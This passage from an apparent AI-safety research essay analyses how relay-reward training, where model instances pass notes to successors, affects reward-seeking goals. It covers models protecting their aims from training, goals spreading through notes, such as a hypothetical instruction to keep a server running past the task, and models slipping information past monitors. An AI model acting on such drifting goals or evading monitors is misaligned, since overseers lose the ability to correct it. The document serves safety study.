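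Notes can also widen instances' aims after training, because a long-term goal that one instance writes down can influence the instances that read it. An on-episode reward seeker may drift towards the wider aim without noticeably losing reward, since the two aims lead to nearly the same actions within an episode. This drift may happen after developers have finished most of their tests.

The author tentatively assigns credences of 55% to on-episode reward seekers, 25% to beyond-episode reward seekers that protect their aim from training, and 20% to beyond-episode reward seekers that don't. These credences are for near-future models and cover only these three types, so they don't show how likely a model is to seek reward in the first place.

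### What relay reward changes

Relay reward removes one of the pressures in this argument, because helping a successor inside the relay no longer lowers the helper's reward. A model that cares about every instance of itself and a model that cares only about its own reward then both write careful notes, so training doesn't push either one toward becoming the other.

The pressure against caring about other instances returns at the end of the relay. In the translation example, the last instance's tips lower the chance of a repair by 0.05 and raise the chance of a good translation by 0.20. If that instance is equally likely to leave tips or not, the reward's slope with respect to care for other instances is $-0.05 \times 0.25 \times 0.20 = -0.0025$. Inside the relay, the slope was positive and nine times as large, at 0.0225. If the same concern for later instances governs both choices, and both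 arise equally often, relay training will strengthen that concern at first.

That balance can change as training continues. When the instance writes careful notes 99% of the time and the three motives are equally strong, the upward slope falls to about 0.0009. It would still leave tips for the translator about 62% of the time, which gives a downward slope of about 0.0023. Training would then reduce the wider concern, or teach the model to distinguish a successor inside the relay from an instance outside it. A model that learned this distinction could value its successors' results without having a beyond-episode goal.

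The downward pressure depends on relays that offer a real chance to help someone outside the relay. Many training environments start afresh for each attempt, so the last instance has nobody to leave tips for. The author makes a similar point about current training, which seems to lack most of the interactions between episodes that would push against a wider self. A relay without such interactions neither penalizes nor creates a concern for later relays, so any such concern would have to come from earlier training or from how the model generalizes.

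How much the argument changes also depends on how often trainers share rewards. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), few methods for training several language models together give every agent the unmodified team reward. Most train only the planning agent or estimate what each agent contributed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training reward combines the team's result with a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay. An agent credited for its contribution to the team can still gain by helping, so even methods that estimate contributions differ from the separate scores that the author expects. In relays, SUPO and Cursor's Composer use the shared result directly.

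If training on shared results becomes common, the author's credence in on-episode reward seekers should probably fall somewhat, since one reason for it was that some interaction between episodes seemed likely. Most of the lost credence would go to beyond-episode reward seekers that don't protect their aim, because a model has no need to hide an aim that training doesn't penalize. The author's other main reasons would still hold: models are poor at protecting their aims, and their idea of the self is easy to change. Relay training may change that idea. If other models share Sol's preference for a continuation over a fork, that suggests they see the self as following one thread of work, and concern for such a self need not extend to other relays.

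A thread can also run longer than the relays rewarded in training. SUPO's agent did better with more summaries than it had written in training. *Reasoning Cache* describes a method that alternates between reasoning and summarizing, with which models kept improving at lengths ten times those in training. An instance that wants its thread's task finished would keep that aim in much longer relays, but an instance with a habit of writing good notes would also keep that habit, so these results don't favour either explanation. They do suggest that the behaviour isn't inherently limited to the trained length.

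The drift through notes that the author describes may happen more easily in a relay-trained model, because training has taught its instances to act on what earlier instances wrote. Suppose one instance adds to its summary that later instances should keep the accounting program's server running after the repair. If this doesn't lower the chance of passing the tests, the relay reward doesn't penalize it, and the next summary may repeat it. The author expects the risk to depend on choices such as whether developers monitor what instances write to one another. Monitoring is easier because the summaries are short and usually in plain language, but a model can still get information past a monitor, as in the loan-application experiment.
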